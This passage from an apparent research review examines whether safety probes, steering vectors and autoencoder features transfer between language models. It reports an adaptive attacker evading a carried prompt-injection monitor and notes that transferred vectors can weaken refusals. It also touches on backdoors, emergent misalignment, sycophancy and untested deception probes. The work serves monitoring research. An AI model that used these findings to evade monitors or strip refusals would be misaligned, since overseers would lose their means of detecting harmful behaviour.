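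A text classifier is another alternative, and it needs no transfer because it doesn't use the model's internal representations. Alpman and Altun trained two, one using word frequencies and one using a small sentence encoder. On harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, both classifiers scored 0.76, while the carried probe scored 0.95. The classifiers also relied more on individual words. On 100 harmless prompts containing alarming vocabulary, they gave false alarms on 22% and 43%, while the carried probe gave none. The sentence encoder classifier did slightly better than the carried probe on prompt injections translated into Turkish, scoring 0.97 to 0.96.

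### Why simple probes travel better

A logistic probe gives extra weight to directions in which the activations vary little, because a small difference between the classes is easy to detect there. This weighting helps the probe on the source model but can make it fail badly on the target.

Suppose the means of two classes differ by 2 in one coordinate with a variance of 1, and by 0.1 in another with a variance of 0.01. The mean-difference probe uses the weights 2 and 0.1. A variance-scaled probe, which is the best linear probe in the source, divides each difference by its variance to get the weights 2 and 10. This scaling raises the source AUROC from 0.92 to 0.94. Now suppose the map sends the second coordinate to a direction in the target that has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the classes. The mean-difference probe still scores 0.92 because it hardly uses that coordinate, while the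 variance-scaled probe falls to 0.61.

Real tuned probes show signs of this. Alpman and Altun computed directions separately from two halves of the training data. The mean differences from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to 0.97, depending on the task, whereas directions with much of the variation divided out had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A tuned probe therefore carries over some noise from a small sample.

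Logistic probes didn't catch up on any of the four tasks as the source's training set grew, although Alpman and Altun had predicted they would. For truthfulness, a larger training set raised a partly tuned probe's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 on the source but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.62 when the probe was carried to the other model. The extra data seems to have made the probe rely more on details peculiar to the source. Cross-validation on the source doesn't guard against this, because those details also raise the cross-validation score.

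A mean difference is the safer default for a carried probe, but prompt injection is the exception. On injections from an unfamiliar collection, carried logistic probes scored 0.835 and carried mean differences scored 0.781. With anchors drawn from prose, code, dialogue and other languages, the scores were 0.944 and 0.887, respectively.

### Long documents, attackers and chains

Three harder tests exposed weaknesses, and only some of them come from the transfer itself.

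Alpman and Altun hid injections in documents of about 4,000 tokens. On these documents, the scores of transferred probes trained on short prompts fell to between 0.72 and 0.76. Native probes trained on the same prompts scored only 0.77, so most of the loss did not come from transfer, and its cause is unknown. A word-frequency classifier scored 0.84 on the long documents.

An attacker who could query the monitor 20 times, trying different prompt endings, lowered the carried probe's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.95. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the carried probe caught only half the attacks, while a native probe caught 83%. Combining carried probes from four layers raised their detection rate to 64%.

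As models are replaced, a developer might carry a probe from an old model to the current one, and later from there to the next. Alpman and Altun tested such chains by composing two rotations fitted on separate sets of sentences. The typical two-step probe kept 96% to nearly 100% of what direct transfer achieved, but the worst chain, for harmful requests, kept 47%. If the oldest model is still available, mapping from it directly each time is safer.

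### Probes that need no fitted map

A rotation must be fitted separately for each pair of models. Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid this because they describe each input only by its similarities to a shared list of anchors.

Relative representations describe an activation by its angles to a set of anchors. They need no fitting step, but they rely on nearly the same assumption as a rotation, that the two models' representations have matching shapes. In a model with two coordinates and anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), an activation that points 30 degrees from the first anchor toward the second has the description (30°, 60°). In a rotated copy of the model, the anchors rotate too, so the description stays the same. But if the second model doubles the first coordinate, the description becomes (16°, 74°). The two models can have different widths, because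 the description always has one number per anchor.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to decide which layers correspond. They used 300 to 600 anchors from each task's own training data. For each target, they picked the source probe that had transferred best among the other source models, without using labels from the target.

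| The probe predicts | Native AUROC | Carried AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer to an exam question (MMLU) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| The right answer to a TruthfulQA question | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether the model will solve a mathematics problem | 0.818 | 0.780 |

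As a control, they copied ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. Those probes performed at chance.

Some carried probes failed completely. Probes for mathematical correctness scored 0.52 when carried into GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached 0.79. The low TruthfulQA average comes mostly from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate of the models on those questions. Every probe carried into it scored near chance, although its native probe worked well. In both cases the target model contained the information but arranged it differently relative to the anchors. The same method carried trivia probes into GPT-OSS successfully, so how well a model works as a target can depend on the probe.

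Rotations did better overall than relative representations when Alpman and Altun compared them across all 30 of their model pairs, using a reimplementation of the all-layer version of relative representations with 600 neutral sentences as anchors. For logistic probes, the typical AUROC over the four tasks was 0.82 with a rotation and 0.71 with relative representations. For mean differences, it was 0.88 and 0.71. Bakker and Louizos had used anchors from the task itself, which also help a rotation, but neither team compared the two methods on such anchors. Even with neutral sentences, relative representations did slightly better on truthfulness and mathematics in a smaller comparison that used logistic probes and a single layer.

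The rotation needs much less storage and time to run. It leaves a single direction in one layer, which takes up about 7 kilobytes. The all-layer method has to read every layer and compare the result with 148 megabytes of stored anchors. This takes about 7 milliseconds per prompt, which is acceptable but thousands of times slower than the rotation.

Bakker and Louizos also hid which anchor in one model corresponded to which in the other, then matched them using only the distances between anchors, much like translating without a dictionary. They recovered only 21% of the matches, but probes transferred with these pairings still kept more than 90% of their original AUROC, perhaps because wrongly matched anchors often had similar meanings.

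### When the label is the model's own behaviour

A request for a bomb recipe is the same request whichever model reads it, but models differ in whether they give in to a user who disagrees with them.

Alpman and Altun tested carried probes on sycophancy. The user states an opinion, and the label is 1 if the model changes its answer to match. Because each model produces its own labels, the same prompt can be positive for one model and negative for another. Over 300 prompts, native mean-difference probes averaged 0.78 and carried ones 0.71. Logistic probes dropped more, from 0.82 to 0.62.

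To find the cause, they ran the source probe in the source model, where no map is involved, and compared its scores with the target's behaviour. The table shows the averages on prompts where the user contradicted what both models would otherwise have said.

| Probe scores from | Compared with the behaviour of | Mean difference | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source probe in the source | Source | 0.913 | 0.907 |
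| Source probe in the source | Target | 0.800 | 0.715 |
| Carried probe in the target | Target | 0.798 | 0.527 |
| Native probe in the target | Target | 0.913 | 0.907 |

For the mean difference, almost all of the loss occurs between the first two rows, before anything is carried to the target model. The two models gave in on different prompts, and their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, not far above chance agreement. A perfect map could only have reproduced the source's scores in the target, which would give an AUROC of 0.800. The rotation reached 0.798.

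Translation has the same problem when a word has no equivalent in the other language. Even a good map places the word's vector near related words, none of which is a correct translation. Adding dictionary pairs or using a more flexible map doesn't help, because the error comes from the missing word rather than the map.

The explanation doesn't cover all of the results. For the logistic probe, the map accounts for about half of the loss. On all 300 prompts, including those where the user already agreed with the model, the map also accounts for about 69% of the mean difference's loss, though that estimate is imprecise. The test also used only 32 claims and four models.

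Some probes for behaviour also transfer well. Sadeghi and Becker built a probe for questions a model can't answer, using labels from six attempts by each model. Their models agreed better on these labels, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, and the carried probes kept 89% to 96% of the native above-chance AUROC. Bakker and Louizos's probes for unsafe replies and correct solutions also depend on the model's own output, and most of them kept much of their performance. Transfer seems to depend on how similarly the two models behave on the same prompts. Where they behave differently, the user needs labels from the new model.

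### Steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker are unusual in carrying both probes and steering vectors between the same models. To compare steering vectors at equal side effects, they set each vector's strength so that the model's predictions on neutral sentences changed by the same amount, since a vector could otherwise appear better just by disturbing the model more. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of above-chance AUROC, while carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect. Steering vectors kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept.

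These results favor probes, but not conclusively. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had decided to call a share of at least 80% strong and one below 50% weak. By these rules, only one case showed strong probing and weak steering, two were strong in both, and nine were inconclusive.

The two percentages also measure different things. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a good probe can get noticeably worse before its AUROC falls much. If the class means are 2.7 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.97. Losing a third of that distance lowers it only to about 0.90, which is still 84% of the native performance. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the distance between classes instead, probes kept 65% to 79% of it and were ahead in 9 of the 12 cases, so the difference remains but is weaker.

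The steering results for unanswerable questions are more worrying. On questions the models had been answering wrongly and inconsistently, carried vectors produced 30% to 79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that native vectors produced. Random directions with the same side effect produced roughly 6% to 30% of that increase, depending on the model. The weakest carried vectors may therefore have done little more than disrupt answers that were already inconsistent.

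A carried probe also needs to be checked before it is used for steering. Even within one model, steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of using the mean difference. Alpman and Altun limited their study to probes after their preliminary attempts to write rotated activations or weights into the target model failed the criteria they had set.

Puri and colleagues found stronger results, but their test was less strict. The table gives their steering scores for ten concepts from the labelled Gemma autoencoder. A score of 100 means the largest possible increase in outputs that express the concept.

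| Steered model | Carried by rotation | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 25 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one layer | 27 to 55 | 2 to 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, several layers | 85 | 2 |

The control leaves little doubt that the directions carry meaning. But the score uses the best result across several steering strengths and doesn't penalize damage to the output. In one sample steered toward Reddit comments, the model repeatedly writes that it isn't sure it understands the joke. Making a model mention London or cats is also easier than changing how it handles a dangerous request.

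Several other studies report that steering vectors transfer between models. Puri and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who transferred vectors using linear maps learned from small sets of contrasting examples. Oozeer and colleagues transferred interventions for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that a planted trigger sets off. Armstrong and colleagues recovered the full native effect for refusal once their anchors included suitable prompts. People can also use transferred vectors to weaken a model's refusals.

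The steering strength used in a test can change the conclusion about how well a vector transfers. When Pinto moved a vector from chat to an agent setting within Llama-3.1-8B, its effect was 0.07 times the chat effect at one strength and 1.11 times at another. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio fell from about 10 at one strength to 0.8 at another. In all five cases that could be scored, the agent setting appeared to amplify steering at one strength and weaken it at another. Recovery between models is also a ratio of two steering effects, so a figure from a single strength is ambiguous in the same way. This applies to Agarwal's 2026 results on steering across architectures, which Pinto describes as win rates at a chosen strength.

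### From language models into image generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred a safety direction from language models to image generators. They computed the direction by averaging the differences between the representations of 1,000 safe prompts and those of unsafe versions of the same scenes, such as a man lying on a pavement and a bloodied corpse there. They fitted the maps between models on 27,000 harmless captions and sentences, so they ran no unsafe text through the target model to build the transferred direction, although they did use such text to build the target's native direction.

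The table shows how many of the pictures generated from 4,703 risky prompts were flagged as unsafe by at least one of two automatic detectors. The carried directions come from Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random direction | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Native direction | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
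| Carried by ridge map | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Carried by rotation | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

The ridge maps recovered 85% to 96% of the native reduction. The rotation seems to outperform the native direction in every case, but on Z-Image-Turbo it did so by degrading the images. A standard measure of drift from normal images, where lower is better, rose from 32 to 74 with the rotation and to 42 with the native direction. On Flux1-Schnell, the rotation outperformed the native direction without this degradation.

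Random directions produced almost no reduction in the two Flux models. In Qwen-Image, however, a random direction produced nearly three quarters of the native reduction, though it degraded image quality more than the native direction did. Controls are necessary because much of the apparent safety in Qwen-Image can come from disturbing the model in any direction.

Each image generator contains a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors. Poppi and colleagues steered that encoder, so they were carrying a direction from one text model to another, though they judged the result by the pictures. The Flux encoder belongs to the T5 family, as does the FLAN-T5 encoder, with which Cárdenas Piepereit could find no usable correspondence. That earlier failure therefore can't be a general property of T5 encoders.

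The success of harmless anchors is more surprising, because Armstrong and colleagues recovered only about half of the refusal effect using ordinary questions. Harmless anchors may have been enough here because this direction describes what a scene contains, and varied captions already differ in related ways. Refusal concerns the model's response, which hardly varies when every prompt is harmless.

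### Sparse autoencoders

Carrying an autoencoder to another model means carrying thousands of probes and steering vectors at once, and many will be imperfect. Chen and colleagues could halve the compute needed to train an autoencoder for a second model in the same family by starting from one carried from the first, but the carried one still needed further training.

Puri and colleagues skipped the training and transferred only the labels. They tested this on 100 random features of the Gemma autoencoder by checking whether the corresponding directions in other models picked out the same texts. With rotations, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86. Average precision, which depends on how many of the top-ranked texts are correct, was between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.05 for random ranking.

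That is good enough to search an unfamiliar model for features about chess or dreams, but much less suitable for an alarm. If the concept is rare in ordinary traffic, a direction with this precision will raise many false alarms for each real case. McCann found only modest correlations between single features even across seeds of one small model, so part of the difficulty may come from the features themselves rather than from differences between architectures.

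### Misalignment and deception

The tools that safety researchers would most like to carry to another model have the least evidence of working there. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The misalignment direction that Syed mapped across model families did no better than random directions. It had been a promising candidate because Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets shared nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8.

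A misalignment direction may fail to transfer for reasons other than the map between models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which need no map. Directions from models trained on bad advice resembled one another, but had low and sometimes negative cosines with directions from models trained on bad code. Removing a medical-advice model's own misalignment direction made it behave better, but removing an insecure-code model's direction from it made it behave worse. If one base model has several such directions, a direction from another model family may have no single counterpart.

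None of the transfer studies described here transferred a probe for deception or hidden goals. Among Alpman and Altun's four main probes, the truthfulness probe lost the most in transfer, and it detects whether a statement is true, not whether the model means to mislead. Puri and colleagues transferred a combination of features about secrets and deception into two Llama models and used it to find related features and steer the text toward that theme, but a model can write about secrets without keeping any. The backdoor work of Oozeer and colleagues comes closest to hidden behaviour, but it removes a behaviour that the researchers had planted and knew about.

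The sycophancy results suggest that a deception probe could fail on the target model even if it is carried over perfectly. Deception labels describe a particular model's behaviour, so the source's labels may be wrong for the target. If the target misleads people in situations where the source would have been honest, the probe can score it as honest. Researchers could test this with two models deliberately trained to lie, on some topics that both lie about and others that only one does. Scoring the source probe against both models' behaviour, as Alpman and Altun did for sycophancy, would distinguish a bad map from a difference in when the models lie.

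## Which measurements predict whether a transferred tool will work?

Testing a transferred tool directly requires labels from the target model, but people often transfer a tool because they have no such labels. They need a measurement that can predict failure from unlabelled text. Researchers in word translation were the first to look for one, and their scores detected large failures better than small differences. The usual scores for networks have a further weakness, because they describe a pair of models as a whole, while a tool depends on one direction in the representation space.

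### Scores for the shape of two word spaces

Søgaard and colleagues proposed eigenvector similarity. For each language, one draws a graph linking every word to its nearest neighbours and forms the graph's Laplacian, D − A. A has a 1 for each link, and D has the number of links of each word on its diagonal. The score adds up the squared differences between the largest eigenvalues of the two Laplacians, using enough of them to cover about 90% of the total:

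Δ = Σ(λᵢ − λ′ᵢ)².

Despite the name, 0 is the best score. Suppose three words form a chain in one language and a triangle in the other. The eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0 for the chain and 3, 3 and 0 for the triangle, so Δ is 4.

Over eight language pairs, Δ ranged from 2.07 for English–Spanish to 7.33 for English–Finnish, and its correlation with MUSE's dictionary-free accuracy had a magnitude of 0.89. But much of the variation in accuracy came from failed searches. For maps that started from identically spelled words, the same data give a correlation of only 0.69 in magnitude. For example, English–Greek had a higher (worse) Δ than Estonian–Finnish, 5.01 versus 3.98, but much higher accuracy, 43% versus 24%.

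Eigenvalues also don't depend on which word is in which position. If both languages had a chain but with different words in the middle, Δ would still be 0. Running the same prompts through two models gives known pairs of representations, which are useful information that this score would leave out.

Gromov–Hausdorff distance measures the worst mismatch between two spaces after the rotation that makes that mismatch smallest. The worst mismatch is the largest distance from any vector to its nearest neighbour in the other space, so one badly placed word can determine the score. In practice, researchers approximate the score. Patra and colleagues found that it correlated well with translation accuracy.

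Relational similarity computes the cosine between every pair of dictionary words in one language and between their translations in the other, then correlates the two lists. A perfect match scores 1. Of the three measures, this is the closest to the condition for an exact rotation, which is that the two Gram matrices are equal.

Marchisio and colleagues compared all three scores with translation accuracy over 25 training runs for each of three languages paired with English.

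| Correlation with accuracy | Expected sign | Bengali | Ukrainian | Tamil | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational similarity | + | −0.03 | −0.54 | −0.54 | 0.17 |
| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | − | 0.28 | −0.23 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Eigenvector similarity | − | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

Within individual languages, only Gromov–Hausdorff distance for Ukrainian had a correlation with accuracy that was in the expected direction and more than negligible. The combined correlation of 0.79 has the wrong sign because Tamil was closest to English by this measure, at about 0.2, but had the lowest accuracy, about 11%. Ukrainian had distances of 0.46 to 0.76 and accuracies of 16% to 17%.

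Training vectors to improve a score didn't always raise accuracy either. When Marchisio and colleagues trained Tamil vectors for higher relational similarity, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.47, but accuracy fell from 11.6% to 10.3%. They computed the score on word pairs used in training and the accuracy on other words, so the vectors may have fitted the training pairs without improving the rest of the space.

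This is a hard test, because runs for the same language differed little in accuracy. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the scores may work only when the spaces differ a lot. But someone choosing between two reasonable source models also faces small differences. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard warn that absolute scores for different language pairs aren't directly comparable, so no single cutoff can apply to all pairs.

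### What a high CKA can hide

For networks, the most common score is CKA. Let K_A and K_B be the two models' Gram matrices for the same n prompts, and let H be the matrix that subtracts the mean. *MIPIC* (2026), a paper on representation learning, gives the standard definition:

HSIC(K_A, K_B) = tr(K_A H K_B H) / (n − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(K_A, K_B) / √(HSIC(K_A, K_A) · HSIC(K_B, K_B)).

In the notation used for fitting maps, this equals ‖C‖² / (‖C_A‖‖C_B‖), where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Squaring gives strong directions disproportionate weight. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davari and colleagues for the finding that a few high-variance directions can dominate CKA.

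Suppose two models each have 100 directions. One direction has a variance of 100 and matches perfectly between the models. The other 99 each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. CKA is then 100² / (100² + 99), or 0.99, although about half of the variance is unrelated. Procrustes similarity, which doesn't square the variances, is 100/199, or 0.50. A probe that relied only on the other 99 directions would fail after transfer.

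Real models show a similar pattern. In comparisons by Armstrong and colleagues, CKA fell only from 0.87 to 0.84 between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the layers. Over the same range, the correlation between the two models' pairwise distances, which is the network version of relational similarity, fell from 0.77 to 0.49, and the R² of linear maps fell from 0.60 to 0.36. Linear maps fit better between models whose distances agreed more, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.67. The distance correlation is therefore more informative than CKA for judging the map, but a well-fitted map may still fail to transfer a particular tool.

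Scores like CKA cannot distinguish between tools transferred between the same layers of two models. Armstrong and colleagues transferred the TruthfulQA and ARC correctness directions between the same layers with the same maps, so for each pair of models, CKA was the same for both directions. Yet with ordinary questions as anchors, recovery was far higher on TruthfulQA than on ARC.

CKA is also above zero for unrelated activations. Gröger and colleagues show that this baseline grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width and n the number of prompts. With 1,000 evenly used dimensions and 10,000 prompts, it is about 0.1. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained language models to match the pattern of similarities in brain scans for 627 sentences. Training raised CKA from 0.10 to 0.34, but the same procedure reached 0.31 with the scans assigned to the wrong sentences.

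Uneven variance changes the CKA baseline, so the baseline has to be measured for each comparison. With shuffled prompts, CKA was about 0.01 in Armstrong and colleagues' study and 0.18 in Zhou and colleagues'.

Searching for the best pair of layers inflates the score further. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores can be well above their average. So when Gröger and colleagues shuffle the prompts to correct the score, they repeat the search over layers. They take a high percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ, set any score below it to zero, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4, but 0.49 if τ is 0.02.

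Armstrong and colleagues' alternative to CKA compares neighbours. For each prompt, it finds the k nearest prompts in each model and measures the fraction that appear in both lists. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n prompts, regardless of the models' widths, so with 10 neighbours and 1,001 prompts it is 1%. Armstrong and colleagues measured an overlap of 37% at mid-depth. This score is harder to inflate than CKA, but it ignores distances, which must match for a rotation to align the two representations. It is not yet known whether the score predicts how much of a tool's performance is recovered after transfer.

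### Map error and the angle between probes

The map's error on new anchors may not predict whether a tool will transfer, even though it seems a more direct warning sign. Of the maps that Alpman and Altun compared, the rotation had the worst fit but transferred probes best. R² averages over all directions, so if a tool's direction holds 0.1% of the variance, a map could lose it entirely and R² would fall by only 0.001.

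Checking the tool's own direction would avoid this averaging. One could run the original probe in the source model and the transferred probe in the target model on the same prompts, then correlate their scores. This needs access to both models but no labels, and the prompts would have to vary in the property the probe detects. The correlation is untested as a predictor of whether a transferred tool will work.

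The cosine between a carried probe and the native one is also a poor predictor of whether the carried probe will work. On Alpman and Altun's mathematics problems, this cosine was only about 0.13, but the carried probe kept about 95% of the native one's above-chance AUROC. This can happen if a network stores the same information in many places. Suppose 60 coordinates carry the same signal with the same noise. The native mean-difference probe weights all 60 equally, while another probe uses just one. Their cosine is 1/√60, or about 0.13, but they rank every prompt in the same order.

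A cosine of 0.13 is also about eight times the typical magnitude, about 0.016, for two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Close agreement with a native direction doesn't guarantee success either. In Phi-3-mini, adding harmful and harmless prompts to the anchors improved the map but made transferred directions worse at removing refusal, with recovery falling from 21–69% to 4–13%. Armstrong and colleagues traced this to scaling activations to length one before computing the direction. Phi-3-mini's own direction worked poorly when computed this way, leaving 81% of harmful prompts refused, compared with 13% when computed from raw activations, and the improved map reproduced that direction more closely.

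Computing the cosine between the carried and native probes usually requires labels in the target to build the native probe. With those labels, one could measure the carried probe's accuracy directly.

### Testing the map inside the target

Armstrong and colleagues' map KL measures how much a map's errors disturb the target model. They ran held-out ordinary questions through both models, mapped the source's last-token activation into the target, and rescaled it to the length of the activation it replaced. They then compared the target's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

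KL = Σp log(p/q),

where p is a token's original probability and q its new one. If two possible tokens go from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, KL is 0.37. If nothing changes, it is 0. Unlike R², the score counts an error only to the extent that it affects the model's predictions.

Pairs of models with lower KL tended to have higher recovery. The rank correlation across pairs was −0.64 for ARC and −0.53 for TruthfulQA. It was weaker for refusal, at −0.35 (95% interval from −0.72 to 0.05), because some targets typically have higher KL than others. Comparing sources for the same target gave a clearer correlation of −0.46.

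Choosing the source with the lowest map KL for each target raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, about halfway to the 80% from the best source in hindsight. However, always using Llama-3.1-70B gave an average of 69% over the other targets. Nobody would have known in advance that it was the best fixed source, but the comparison suggests that choosing by map KL may work partly because it leads to sources that work well for all targets.

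All these refusal figures come from maps fitted on ordinary questions. When the anchors covered the tool, choosing the source helped little more, so map KL is mainly useful when the coverage score is low and better anchors aren't available.

### When the probe itself is unreliable

A transfer may fail because of a flaw in the original tool. Rahbar studied this in one multilingual model, XGLM-1.7B, so no map was needed. Probes were trained in 17 languages to recognise correct subject–verb agreement, and each was applied to the other 16. Accuracy after transfer was lower between languages whose grammars differed more (correlation −0.66), which looks like the distance effect familiar from word translation.

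But the probes' accuracy on their own languages also fell with distance, with a correlation of −0.74. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, they did no better than guessing, so they had nothing useful to transfer. Without those four languages, the correlation between transfer and distance weakened to −0.47.

The four languages were also among the five most distant from the rest, so excluding them narrowed the range of distances, which weakens a correlation by itself. Rahbar concludes that the data can't separate the effect of distance from that of unreliable probes. A shortage of examples probably didn't cause the failures, since 16 languages had 180 training pairs each and Basque, with 163, reached 75.5% accuracy.

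An apparent effect of model size in Armstrong and colleagues' study may have a similar cause. With good anchors, ARC directions from every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86%, while those from the two smallest sources recovered between −25% and 89%. The two smallest models' own directions barely worked on ARC, with one raising accuracy from 45% to 49% and the other lowering it from 37% to 34%.

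Counting pairs as independent observations can also create false effects. Across Rahbar's 272 language pairs, steering seemed to weaken with distance (p = 0.0006), but the effect was no longer significant when the 17 languages were the units of analysis (p = 0.155). For the same reason, Armstrong and colleagues resampled whole models, which gave intervals two to three times wider than those from resampling pairs.

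### Minimum checks

No single score replaces a test of the tool itself. The evidence supports at least these checks:

1. Test the tool on new labelled prompts in the source model. If it barely works there, a better map won't help.
2. Compare a carried steering vector with random directions of the same strength, including a random source direction carried through the same map.
3. Shuffle the pairing between the two models' activations and recompute every similarity score. Then refit the map on the shuffled pairs and carry the tool again. Whatever remains doesn't come from a correspondence between the models.
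4. Test the map on a domain left out of the anchors, as well as on prompts from the domain where the tool will run, since Armstrong and colleagues' single-domain maps usually failed elsewhere.
5. Set the alarm threshold on the target's own benign traffic, and then run known unsafe prompts. A low false-alarm rate isn't enough, because a bad probe can achieve it too. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a logistic probe on relative representations gave about 5% false alarms but caught only 6% of unsafe prompts.
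6. If the tool monitors the model's behaviour, label some of the target's own responses. With 25 positive and 25 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.12. That is enough to tell a working probe from guessing, but not to tell 0.8 from 0.7.
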